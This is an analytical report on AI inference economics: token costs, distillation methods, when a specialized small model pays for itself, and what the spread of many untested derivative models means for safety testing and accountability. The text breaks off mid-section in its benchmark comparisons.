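# Inference Costs, Specialized Distilled Models and AI Oversight

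## Inference cost, distillation and the question of oversight

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Training is a one-time expense, but inference costs money on every request. One common way to reduce this cost is distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and may still do nearly as well on a narrow task. If enough companies do this, production work could move from a few large general-purpose models, which their developers test before release, to many small ones that no outsider has examined. This raises the questions of whether the shift is happening and, if so, whether safety training, safety testing and regulation can extend to the small models.

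A hypothetical company receives 100,000 customer emails a month and wants to sort each one into a folder, such as billing, refund or technical fault. It sends every email to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time, which returns the name of a folder. The work is easy and repetitive, so someone in finance asks whether a cheaper model would do.

### What a token costs

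Developers count and price the use of language models in tokens. A token is usually a word or part of one, so a longish email might come to 400 tokens and the folder's name to one. To produce each token of output, the model runs a calculation over its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training has fixed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the cost in the simplest case, with one chip, a short prompt and a model that uses all its parameters for every token:

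GPU seconds per token = max( p·N / (b·B), 2·N / C )

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the chip's memory read speed, b the number of requests it handles together, and C the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second. The first term is the time the chip spends reading the parameters, shared among the b requests. The second is the time it spends on arithmetic, at two operations per parameter. The chip does both at once, so the slower one determines the cost.

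*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), which compares language models with a much older word-counting method, gives figures for a model of about the size the email company might consider. The model has 1.48 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 2.96 gigabytes, and the graphics card reads 936 gigabytes per second. If the card handles one text at a time, it needs at least 3.2 milliseconds for each, which limits it to about 316 texts per second. The measured peak was 200 texts per second. At that rate, the card would process a month of the company's emails in a little over eight minutes and sit idle for the rest of the month.

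Idle hardware matters because the cost per token depends on the batch size, b. The hardware can read the parameters once to serve many requests, so the cost per token falls as the batch grows, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A large provider with steady traffic can keep its batches full, but a company that runs a small model on its own chip for only a few emails often cannot, and it may then pay more per token than the formula first suggests.

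Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters, the active ones, work on any given token. The number of active parameters determines the amount of arithmetic, but this design saves less on memory because different requests in a batch use different experts. By Erdil's formula, if one expert in eight is active per token, a batch of 32 requests will on average use about 99% of them, and the provider has to keep all of them in fast memory. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts this memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. The model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token, which adds to the memory load for long inputs but matters little for short emails.

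A "small model" here means one with far fewer active parameters than the frontier models of its time, so the cutoff changes as frontier models change.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass for each. PitchBook (2026) observes in a note for investors that Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus model, and OpenAI six times as much on Sol and Luna. Sorting email is therefore cheap, unless the model reasons first. At a ratio of five to one, a 400-token prompt and a one-token answer cost as much as 405 input tokens. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before giving the same folder name, the total is equivalent to 5,405 input tokens, about thirteen times as much. For this reason, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The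 Price of Progress*, warn against comparing models by price per token, since a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per task.

### What the customer pays

The email company sees a price list, and how closely the prices follow the costs depends on the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so several inference providers (companies that run models on their own hardware and sell access) can offer the same one, and competition keeps their prices down. Erdil found that in 2024 Fireworks, one such provider, charged 20 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 90 cents for the 70-billion-parameter version. These prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

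Developers of closed models have more room to cut prices. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference computing in 2025 against $4.5 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 40%. Its similar estimate for OpenAI is $4 billion against $6 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. SemiAnalysis estimates that inference margins have since climbed from under 40% to over 70%, while the average price per token fell. These are outsiders' estimates, and the companies' own accounts do not show whether they are right. Sacra, a private-company research firm, calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, but that spending covers more than serving customers. If the higher margins are right, a frontier developer could cut its price substantially to keep the email company's business.

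Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten per year. They attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms, including distillation, and the rest to better chips and stiffer competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because those models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. Sorting emails has not become harder, so the company benefits from the falling prices and doesn't need the more expensive models. But falling prices also reduce how much a custom model can save, which makes its cost harder to recover.

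### How distillation works

Suppose the company sends last year's emails through the frontier model and saves the emails and answers as a training set. The simplest kind of distillation needs only this text. The company trains a small open-weight model on the pairs of email and answer until it gives the same answers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call this sequence-level distillation.

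The teacher's saved text, however, omits the probabilities behind it. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. For an email about a double charge, the teacher might give "billing" 70%, "refund" 25% and "technical" 5%, but the saved answer is just "billing". A student trained on the probabilities also learns that "refund" was a serious candidate. The company needs closer access to the teacher to get these probabilities, and the standard method requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

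In practice developers often combine the teacher's probabilities with ordinary reference answers. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = (1 − α)·L_CE + α·L_KD

L_CE, the cross-entropy term, is large when the student gives the reference answer a low probability. L_KD, the distillation term, measures how far the student's whole set of probabilities is from the teacher's (the forward Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), and it is zero when the two agree. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5. If the student gives the double-charge email 50% "billing", 30% "refund" and 20% "technical", and the reference answer is "billing", then L_CE is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The teacher gives the same labels 70%, 25%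 and 5%, so L_KD is 0.12 and the combined loss is 0.41. With α at 0, only the reference answers count. The email company's reference answers came from the teacher, so both terms train the student to match the teacher.

Neither term addresses a problem that appears with longer outputs. If the company also wants its model to draft replies, the student is trained to continue sentences that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake that the teacher would never make can leave the student with a text unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which a small error rate ε per step leads to a total error of up to the order of εT² over T steps, so doubling the length can quadruple the total error.

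On-policy distillation addresses this by training on the student's own outputs. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes the probability it assigns to each token, and training makes the student less likely to produce the tokens that the teacher considers improbable. The usual measure is the reverse KL divergence, which favours learning one good way of answering over covering everything the teacher might have written. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by an AI company, gives the example of a 4-billion-parameter student that treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer did not, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

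On-policy distillation can require much less training compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Qwen3's developers in which distillation brought a student model to 74.4% on a mathematics contest using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920. The method should add little when the output is a one-word folder name, because the student has written no earlier text that could contain mistakes.

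Song and Zheng describe experiments in which improving the teacher model helped at first but then made the student worse, with the student's size and amount of training held fixed.

### Neighbouring techniques

Distillation overlaps with several other ways of making one model from another. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, and distillation from text amounts to fine-tuning on examples that another model wrote. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a rank-8 add-on has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the block. Budathoki and colleagues used LoRA to train their distilled students. Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-32 add-on trailed full training in quality by 13% after distillation from text and by 6% after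 the on-policy stage. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. This lowers p in Erdil's formula, so going from 16 bits to 8 halves the reading time. Pruning removes parameters.

| Technique | What it does | Access to the parent model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with or without LoRA | Trains the parent further | Its weights, or a tuning service that their owner runs |
| Quantization | Stores the parent's parameters in fewer bits | Its weights |
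| Pruning | Removes some of the parent's parameters | Its weights |
| Distillation from text | Trains a student on the teacher's answers | Its answers only |
| Distillation from probabilities, including on-policy | Trains a student on the teacher's token probabilities | Its weights, or an interface that returns the probabilities |

A developer that keeps its weights private therefore controls most of these routes, but anyone who can buy answers from a model is technically able to distil from it. The resulting models are all derivatives, meaning models made from another by distillation, fine-tuning, merging or compression. The email company's model would have two parents, the open-weight model it started from and the frontier model that supplied the answers. A model's lineage is the record of its parents, but the finished file need not list the frontier model.

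### Four separate claims

The email company's new model would be cheaper, smaller and more specialized than the old one, and it would add one to the number of models in use. Across the industry, cost, size, specialization and the number of models can each change without the others.

Inference costs can fall even without small models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. GPT-5.2 was more expensive per token, so the saving came from using fewer tokens.

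Small models can be generalists. Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT, one of the student models in the experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, has about two billion parameters and follows all kinds of instructions. A specialized model has been trained further for a single task, domain or company, and it need not be small or distilled. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, the model's size stayed the same, at 8 billion parameters.

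Training more specialists need not increase the number of models in service, either. Song and Zheng describe methods that train several specialists and then distil them into one student, though the student does not automatically keep every specialist's strengths. The number in service can also grow without new training when a company installs a router, software that sends each request to one of several existing models, often trying a cheap one first.

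The last two claims matter most for oversight. Earlier tests of a model remain as good as they were when its price falls, but they might not apply if a thousand companies each used their own modified version.

### What oversight has to do

Overseeing a model requires knowing that it exists, testing it, and being able to hold someone responsible for it. This is comparatively manageable with frontier models, whose developers are few and well known. These developers carry out alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as they intend, including by refusing harmful requests. They also run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do dangerous or unwanted things.

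The email company's model has no launch and may never appear in public, and the usual statistics can miss it. Activant Capital, an investment firm, points out that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, does not host fine-tuned models, while they account for 95% of the tokens that Fireworks processes. The 95% figure comes from an investor and covers one provider, but OpenRouter's figures leave out fine-tuned models whatever their exact share.

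Test results for a parent model are not enough to show that a model distilled from it is safe. Budathoki and colleagues found that the attack success rate, a common measure of the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, generally rose after distillation on entirely harmless material. Good scores on ordinary benchmarks provide only limited reassurance, since Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall. These problems matter more when a model writes to customers than when a program accepts only a folder name from it, which leaves little room for harm.

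Responsibility is spread over at least four parties. One developer published the open-weight model and chose its original alignment training. Another sold the teacher model's answers that the student trained on. The email company chose the data and the use, and an inference provider may run the finished model. If a reply gives a customer dangerous advice, the email company is the obvious place to start, but it may lack the staff and tools to find out which stage of training went wrong. The teacher's developer may not know that the student exists.

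## Cost models: when a specialized model pays for itself

Before anyone has to oversee the email company's own model, the company has to decide whether the model is worth building. Suppose it processes V tokens a month, pays p_g per token for a general model and would pay p_s for a specialized one. Upkeep of the specialized model costs m a month, which covers monitoring, occasional retraining and somebody's time. Building and testing it costs F, once. After T months in use, the model has paid for itself if

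T · [V·(p_g − p_s) − m] > F

The expression in square brackets is the net monthly saving. If it is zero or less, the company never recovers F.

In an invented example, a large company sends 10 billion tokens a month to a general model at $3 per million and pays $30,000. A specialized model at $0.30 per million would cut the bill to $3,000. After $12,000 a month in upkeep, the company would save $15,000 a month, so it would recover a building and testing cost of $90,000 in six months. But if the price of the general model halves after month three, the company has recovered only $45,000. The general model would then cost $15,000 a month, so the $12,000 saved by using the specialized model only covers its upkeep, and the company never recovers the other $45,000.

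The email company is in a worse position because its volume is so low. Its 100,000 emails a month, at 400 tokens each, come to 40 million tokens. Those tokens cost about $120 at $3 per million, and the specialized model would save $108 of that. If upkeep costs $12,000 a month, a company needs about 4.4 billion tokens a month, or 11 million such emails, for the savings to cover upkeep alone. A simple email sorter should need far less upkeep, but even at $500 a month the company would lose money.

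The condition also assumes that the two models do the job equally well. If the small one misfiled an extra 1% of the emails, and each mistake cost 50 cents of a clerk's time to fix, the company would spend $500 a month fixing mistakes to save $108 on tokens. V can also change, since customers may use more tokens when the price drops (economists call the strength of this response price elasticity).

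### How fast the general price falls

The halving after three months in the example is close to the measured trend. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The estimate tracks over time the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

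*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's most striking case. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at about 30 cents per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. This case is far from typical, since at the average rate the price would have fallen about 47-fold over those 18 months. But Luna is a general model that anyone can buy, so its customers got the lower price without training a model themselves.

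Estimates of the trend depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI found earlier, with data to the start of 2025, that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI used prices per token, while the 5-fold to 10-fold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues uses the cost of running a whole benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues split the models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, they found that the price of the highest band fell 31-fold per year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold.

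This difference matters a lot because companies usually consider a specialized model for easy work. The table below applies four of these rates to the invented example. It assumes both prices fall smoothly at the same rate while upkeep stays at $12,000.

| Fall in both prices per year | Source of the rate | Net saving reaches zero after | Recovered by then, against a cost of $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
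| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest band | 18 months | $119,000 (break-even in month nine) |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end of the main estimate | 6 months | $39,000 |
| 13-fold | Roodman, five benchmarks | 4 months | $25,000 |
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, highest band | 3 months | $18,000 |

With these numbers, the specialized model pays for itself only if prices fall by less than a factor of about two per year. It is uncertain whether prices fall that slowly for sorting email or filling in forms, since none of these studies measured such tasks. The prices businesses actually pay have fallen more slowly than most of the benchmark prices. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the effective price American businesses pay per million tokens fell 41% in about six months, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by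 early September. This average also changes when businesses switch between cheaper and more expensive models, so it is not a price for fixed capability.

Most of the causes of the decline help specialized and general models alike. Chips are the clearest example. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and anyone who rents the chips can benefit. Better serving software also lowers the cost per token for models of any size. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so providers are getting more work out of each unit of it.

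Epoch AI explains that newer small models can match older large ones, partly through distillation, and that developers can train models to reason in fewer words. A customer of a general model gets these training improvements by changing the model's name in a line of code, but the owner of a specialized model has to choose a new base model and train again, spending part of F again.

Even an equal percentage fall in both prices weakens the case for a specialized model. If prices of $3 and $0.30 both fall tenfold, the gap between them shrinks from $2.70 to $0.27. Upkeep is mostly wages and does not fall with the price of tokens, though it may drop as AI agents take over more of the engineering. The case looks better for a company whose task needs the newest frontier model, because the cost of running those models has been rising, but such tasks are also the hardest to give to a small model.

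### Trying the small model first

A company does not have to choose one model for everything. It can send each request to the small model and pass it on to the large one only if the answer looks unreliable. If a request costs c_s on the small model and c_l on the large one, and the company passes on a share e, the average cost per request is

c_s + e·c_l

Sending every request to the large model costs c_l per request, so the company breaks even when the share it passes on, e, equals 1 − c_s/c_l. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, that share is 90%. If the company passes on only 30%, it pays 40% of what it would pay using the large model alone.

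Upkeep greatly reduces the share of requests a company can pass on and still save money. In the invented example, passing on a share e of requests adds $30,000·e to the monthly bill, so the net saving falls from $15,000 to $15,000 − $30,000·e. If the company passes on 20% of its requests, payback takes ten months instead of six, and at 50% there is no saving.

The company also needs a way to decide which answers to pass on. If a checking step costs c_v per request, the limit on e drops to 1 − (c_s + c_v)/c_l. Lengthy reasoning alone can eliminate the small model's cost advantage. In the earlier calculation, reasoning made the email-sorting request about thirteen times as expensive, so a small model at a tenth of the price that reasons first costs about 1.3 times as much as a large model that answers directly, and no value of e gives a saving.

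The formula does not count wrong answers that the check misses, so a company could lower e and its token bill by accepting every answer.

If software can tell from the request alone which model it needs, the company avoids paying for both models on hard requests. The average cost is then (1 − e)·c_s + e·c_l, plus the cost of the router. With e at 30% and a price ratio of one to ten, the bill before router costs is 37% of the original instead of 40%, a small saving that router mistakes could erase.

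### The case for small models in agents

The best-developed argument that specialized small models will win on cost concerns agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps by calling tools and other software. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, define a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 they would have counted most models below 10 billion parameters. They contend that such models are powerful enough for most of an agent's work, better suited to it and necessarily cheaper. They give seven premises:

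1. Small models are already capable enough. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster.
2. Small models cost less. Serving one with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper, in latency, energy and arithmetic, than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning it takes only a few GPU-hours.
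3. Small models are more flexible. A developer can afford to train several specialists and change them when users' needs, output formats or local regulations change.
4. Agents use only a narrow part of what a language model can do, because their long, careful prompts confine it to a few tasks.
5. Agents need output in a strict format that other software can read. A model trained on a single format is less likely to slip into a different one.
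6. Agents can mix models. A large model can do the planning and call small ones for routine steps.
7. Agents produce their own training data, since a developer can save the prompt and answer from every call to a large model.

In the break-even condition, the second premise lowers p_s, and cheap fine-tuning and free training data lower F. The narrowness of the work suggests that the small model will rarely need help. These assumptions are plausible for a task like sorting email. The cost range should be adjusted downward, though, because it measures computation rather than the prices customers pay. On the 2024 price list that Erdil examined, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 cost only 4.5 times as much as the 8-billion-parameter version. Mixture-of-experts designs further narrow the gap in computation.

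Belcak and colleagues also describe how to convert an existing agent. The developer first logs the agent's calls to the large model, except those in which the agent talks to a person. Once the log holds 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the developer removes private data and uses clustering to group similar requests, such as extracting data or summarizing one kind of document. For each group, the developer picks a candidate small model based on its benchmark results, licence and memory needs, then fine-tunes it on the logged examples, sometimes by distillation. The developer then retrains the small models and the router from time to time as usage changes. The first five steps belong to F and the last to m. The procedure includes safeguards for private data but no safety evaluation of the finished models, and every round of retraining produces new derivatives.

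"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates what share of the calls in three open-source agents specialized small models could handle reliably. It puts the share at 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. If a small model costs a tenth as much per call as the large one, and all calls to the large model cost the same, the bills would fall by 54%, 36% and 63%. These shares are judgments about the kinds of work each agent does, and the paper does not test them by replacing any models. The calls left for the large model are also probably longer and more expensive than average.

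One of the three objections the paper answers is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that the scaling studies behind this view hold the architecture fixed and ignore fine-tuning, that a small model is cheap enough to reason for longer, and that agents break problems into steps too simple to need broad understanding. The last reply is the most convincing for routine work, but it holds only if something else, usually a large model or a programmer, has broken the problem up correctly.

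Another objection is that large models have a head start. By the paper's figures, companies invested $57 billion in hosting infrastructure in 2024, ten times the market for access to the models, and the industry has built its tools and habits around central services. The paper accepts that this could decide the outcome and gives no date for a shift. The remaining objection, economies of scale, is the most serious for the cost argument.

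NVIDIA invited critiques and set up a page to publish them. A letter there from Alexei Novikov supports the paper and adds a reason that has little to do with price: many financial institutions cannot send personal data or bank secrets to an outside company's model. Because these institutions cannot buy a frontier model on the open market, its market price is not their p_g.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question. It makes two of the model families that the paper offers as evidence, Nemotron-H and Hymba, and the serving software in one of the replies. It sells the consumer graphics cards on which small models would run, but it also supplies the data centres that serve large models, so it would profit from either outcome. NVIDIA states on its project page that the views in the paper are those of the authors.

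### Idle capacity and shared base models

The objection from economies of scale is partly about the idle hardware described earlier, which is a bigger problem for a specialist that serves a single company than for a general model with thousands of customers. A company running its own model also has to pay for hardware setup and skilled staff, which comparisons of token prices tend to leave out.

Idle chip time can be expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the price of $0.30 per million tokens comes from a chip that costs $3,000 a month and handles 10 billion tokens a month when fully used. A company with 1 billion tokens a month would still pay $3,000, or $3 per million, the same as for the general model. The email company, with 40 million tokens a month, would pay $75 per million.

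Belcak and colleagues call this a valid view and say that "the jury is still out", but they reply that newer scheduling software, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo, makes it easier to divide a cluster flexibly among models, and that set-up costs are falling. Flexible scheduling helps a provider with many customers move chips between models, but it does much less for a company with a single chip and too few emails.

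A stronger reply comes from the low-rank adapters described earlier, although the paper mentions these mainly as a cheap way to train. A provider can load one base model into memory and keep a separate small adapter for each customer. When requests from different customers arrive together, the chip reads the base model's parameters once for the whole batch. It then adds a correction to each request from that customer's adapter. For a block of parameters W, an input x and customer i, the output is

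y_i = W·x + B_i·A_i·x

where A_i and B_i are the two thin matrices that make up the adapter. At rank 8, as in the earlier example, the adapter has about 0.4% as many parameters as its block. If a batch holds 32 requests for 32 different adapters, the chip reads about 12.5% more parameters than it would for the base model alone. With 32 separate full models it would read 32 times as many.

With adapters, all the customers who share the base model contribute to the load on the chip. Ten companies with 1 billion tokens each can fill the chip in the example, and each then pays little more than $0.30 per million tokens. The provider also employs the staff who maintain the hardware. Sharing the base model removes much of the idle-capacity objection by giving specialized models the same central serving that makes general models cheap.

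This arrangement requires all customers to use the same base model, so it does not work for a model whose owner has changed every parameter or pruned some away. Adapters can also perform worse than full training, as Thinking Machines Lab found. A provider that wants to retire an old base model has to persuade every customer to retrain. The base model may also be large, so the customer gets a specialized model but not a small one. Still, once the base model is running, adding another derivative costs the provider almost nothing, so hardware costs do little to limit the number of models in use.

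### When distilling beats ordinary training

Both the adapter and the fully fine-tuned model start from a small base model that somebody else has trained. Developers can train such a base model on ordinary text or distil it from a larger model, and the choice affects how cheap and plentiful good base models become. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and Oxford tested when each method works better. They trained student and teacher models of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and scored them by cross-entropy on ordinary text, where lower is better.

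For ordinary training they use a formula of this form:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no model can remove. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. As D grows, the data term shrinks towards zero and the model approaches the best performance its size allows. A distilled student learns faster at first from the teacher's probabilities, but an imperfect teacher can limit its performance later. Ordinary training therefore always matches distillation, given enough data or computing.

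Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient only under two conditions. The student's training budget must stay below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. The teacher must also already exist or have uses beyond this one student. A rough version of their cost formula shows why the second condition matters:

operations ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student, with N_S parameters, on D_S tokens. The second is the compute used to run the teacher, with N_T parameters, over the same tokens to get its probabilities. The third is the compute used to train the teacher on D_T tokens. Running a teacher three times the student's size over the data takes as much compute as training the student. If the developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training gives a better model for the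 same total compute. If the developer already sells access to the teacher, the third term disappears, and storing the probabilities for reuse spreads the second term across several students.

They also help to explain why a better teacher can produce a worse student. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own error rate. The student gets worse when the teacher's ability to learn is too far ahead of its own, so the most expensive teacher is not always the best one to buy.

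These results concern training a model from scratch, so they do not predict how well a fine-tuned email sorter will work. The email company's teacher already exists, and its 100,000 emails contain about 40 million tokens, far less than the billions in the experiments. Large developers do face the choice the study describes. A developer with a frontier model in service has a strong reason to distil a family of small models from it, because each extra student makes better use of a teacher the developer has already paid for.

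### What a testing duty would add

So far F has covered whatever testing a company chooses to do. If a law required a safety evaluation of every derivative, at a cost of s, F would become F + s. In the invented example, each extra $15,000 delays payback by one month, so a $30,000 evaluation would move it from six months to eight. If the law also required a new evaluation after every retraining, a company that retrains each quarter would spend another $10,000 a month on average, which would cut the net saving to $5,000 a month and move payback to two years.

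A fixed cost per model affects small derivatives most. Suppose an adapter costs $3,000 to build and handles 1 billion tokens a month, saving $2,700 a month on tokens but needing $1,200 a month of upkeep. The net saving is $1,500 a month, so the adapter pays for itself in two months. Adding a $30,000 evaluation would extend that to 22 months, and by then the price of general models would probably have fallen too far for the adapter to recover its cost.

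The $30,000 is invented, and there is little evidence on the real figure. Gundlach and colleagues note that some evaluations of the most advanced models cost thousands of dollars, and that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark. Those tests measure the abilities of a large reasoning model. Running a small model through 10,000 test requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $3 at the price in the example. Most of the cost of a serious safety evaluation would probably be people's time to design tests that fit the model's use, judge the answers and write up the results.

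The form of the duty would therefore matter as much as its existence. An automatic test that a provider runs on every adapter it hosts might add a few dollars to F without changing any company's decision. A full evaluation by outside experts would push many companies back to a general model, whose developer spreads the cost of testing over all its customers. The expense would also give a company with a cheap derivative a reason not to declare it. A duty that began only above a certain volume would exempt low-volume derivatives but leave them untested.

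## Benchmark experiments: small models against frontier models

The cost calculations assumed that the cheaper model does the job as well as the expensive one. Many experiments test this assumption, but often with a small general-purpose model or a very large, low-priced one instead of the small specialized model that the email company has in mind. In some, the experimenters changed only the instructions.

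### Small general-purpose models on everyday questions

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons. It tested over 20 general-purpose open-weight models, all available by October 2025, on more than a million questions. Each model had at most 20 billion active parameters and can run on a powerful desktop computer. About half of the questions were real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection, and nearly half were reasoning questions in subjects like mathematics and physics. The other 38,500 came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA. The frontier models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have all since overtaken.

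The headline result is that at least one of the small models answered correctly on 88.7% of the questions, but nobody can know in advance which model that will be. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.4% correctly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 60.0% and the 4-billion-parameter version 49.6%. GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters in total, so it needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

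Choosing the best answer afterwards especially inflates scores on multiple-choice questions. If 20 models guessed independently among ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the true effect is smaller. Still, it helps explain how the best of 20-odd small models beat the best of three frontier models on three of the four question sets. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect. The multiple-choice questions also count heavily toward the 71.4% figure. It equals the plain average of GPT-OSS-120B's four scores, so the two multiple-choice tests make up half of it, though they contain less than 4% of the questions.

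The chat prompts have no answer key, so an AI judge compared each small model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. A win or a tie counted as a success. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 88.9% of the chat prompts, but Qwen3-235B was not the strongest model available. On the reasoning questions, which do have answer keys, GPT-5 scored 82.9%, Qwen3-235B 70.0% and GPT-OSS-120B 64.9%.

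The paper reports that at least one small model could answer 88.3% of reasoning questions in its main comparison but 63.0% in a breakdown by field. The lower figure seems safer to rely on, and it is consistent with the 80.7% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues use to estimate savings.

Intelligence per watt is the share of questions a model answers correctly divided by the average power the chip draws. In 2023, the best small model, Mixtral 8x7B, answered 23.2% correctly on an NVIDIA workstation card, and the published ratio implies a power draw of about 293 watts. The best small model of 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 48.7% correctly. By 2025, GPT-OSS-120B answered 71.3% correctly on an Apple M4 Max at about 171 watts. From 2023 to 2025, accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell by a factor of 1.7, so intelligence per watt improved 5.3-fold.

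Accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B scores about seven times as high per watt as the M4 Max, but it needs 37 seconds per question instead of 3.5. Energy, measured in joules, is power multiplied by time, and per joule the phone's lead shrinks to a factor of two. Electricity bills are for energy, so accuracy per joule is the better guide to cost.

Data centres are far more efficient by that measure. GPT-OSS-120B gives about 31 times as many correct answers per joule on an NVIDIA B200 handling 64 requests at once as it does on the M4 Max handling one at a time. The energy savings in the study come mainly from using a smaller model, since moving a model to a local machine does not in itself save energy.

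Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate those savings by simulating a day of 80.2 million requests, with a router choosing between four small models and Qwen3-235B. A perfect router would cut the cost by 73.8%, and one that is right 80% of the time would cut it by 59.0%. The simulation loses no quality because it passes every misrouted request back to the large model, which a real router could do only after detecting the error.

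*Small Is Beautiful* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) takes the study as evidence that the vast majority of inference will move to local hardware. Progress since October 2025 makes this more plausible for chat, but it is much less certain for agents, which the main experiment left out. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites a finding that an average agentic coding task uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as one turn of a chat about code. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did run a small test on 245 agent tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B completed about 30% of the tasks that used a computer terminal. The test included no closed frontier model, so it does not measure the gap between local and frontier models.

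The study also found that small models improved very little on the hardest reasoning questions, from 3% correct in 2023 to 5% in 2025. But a low score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers put a question in this group if the 2025 models could not solve it. The next-hardest group, where success rose from 8% to 32%, is more informative.

### The cost of a solved task

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents, on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks in an internal coding test at an average of $1.41 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's cloud division says Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, which implies about $14.10 per task for Opus. Despite its low cost, Ergo is not a small model in total size.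 It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

A failed attempt also costs money, so the price per attempt has to be divided by the share of tasks solved:

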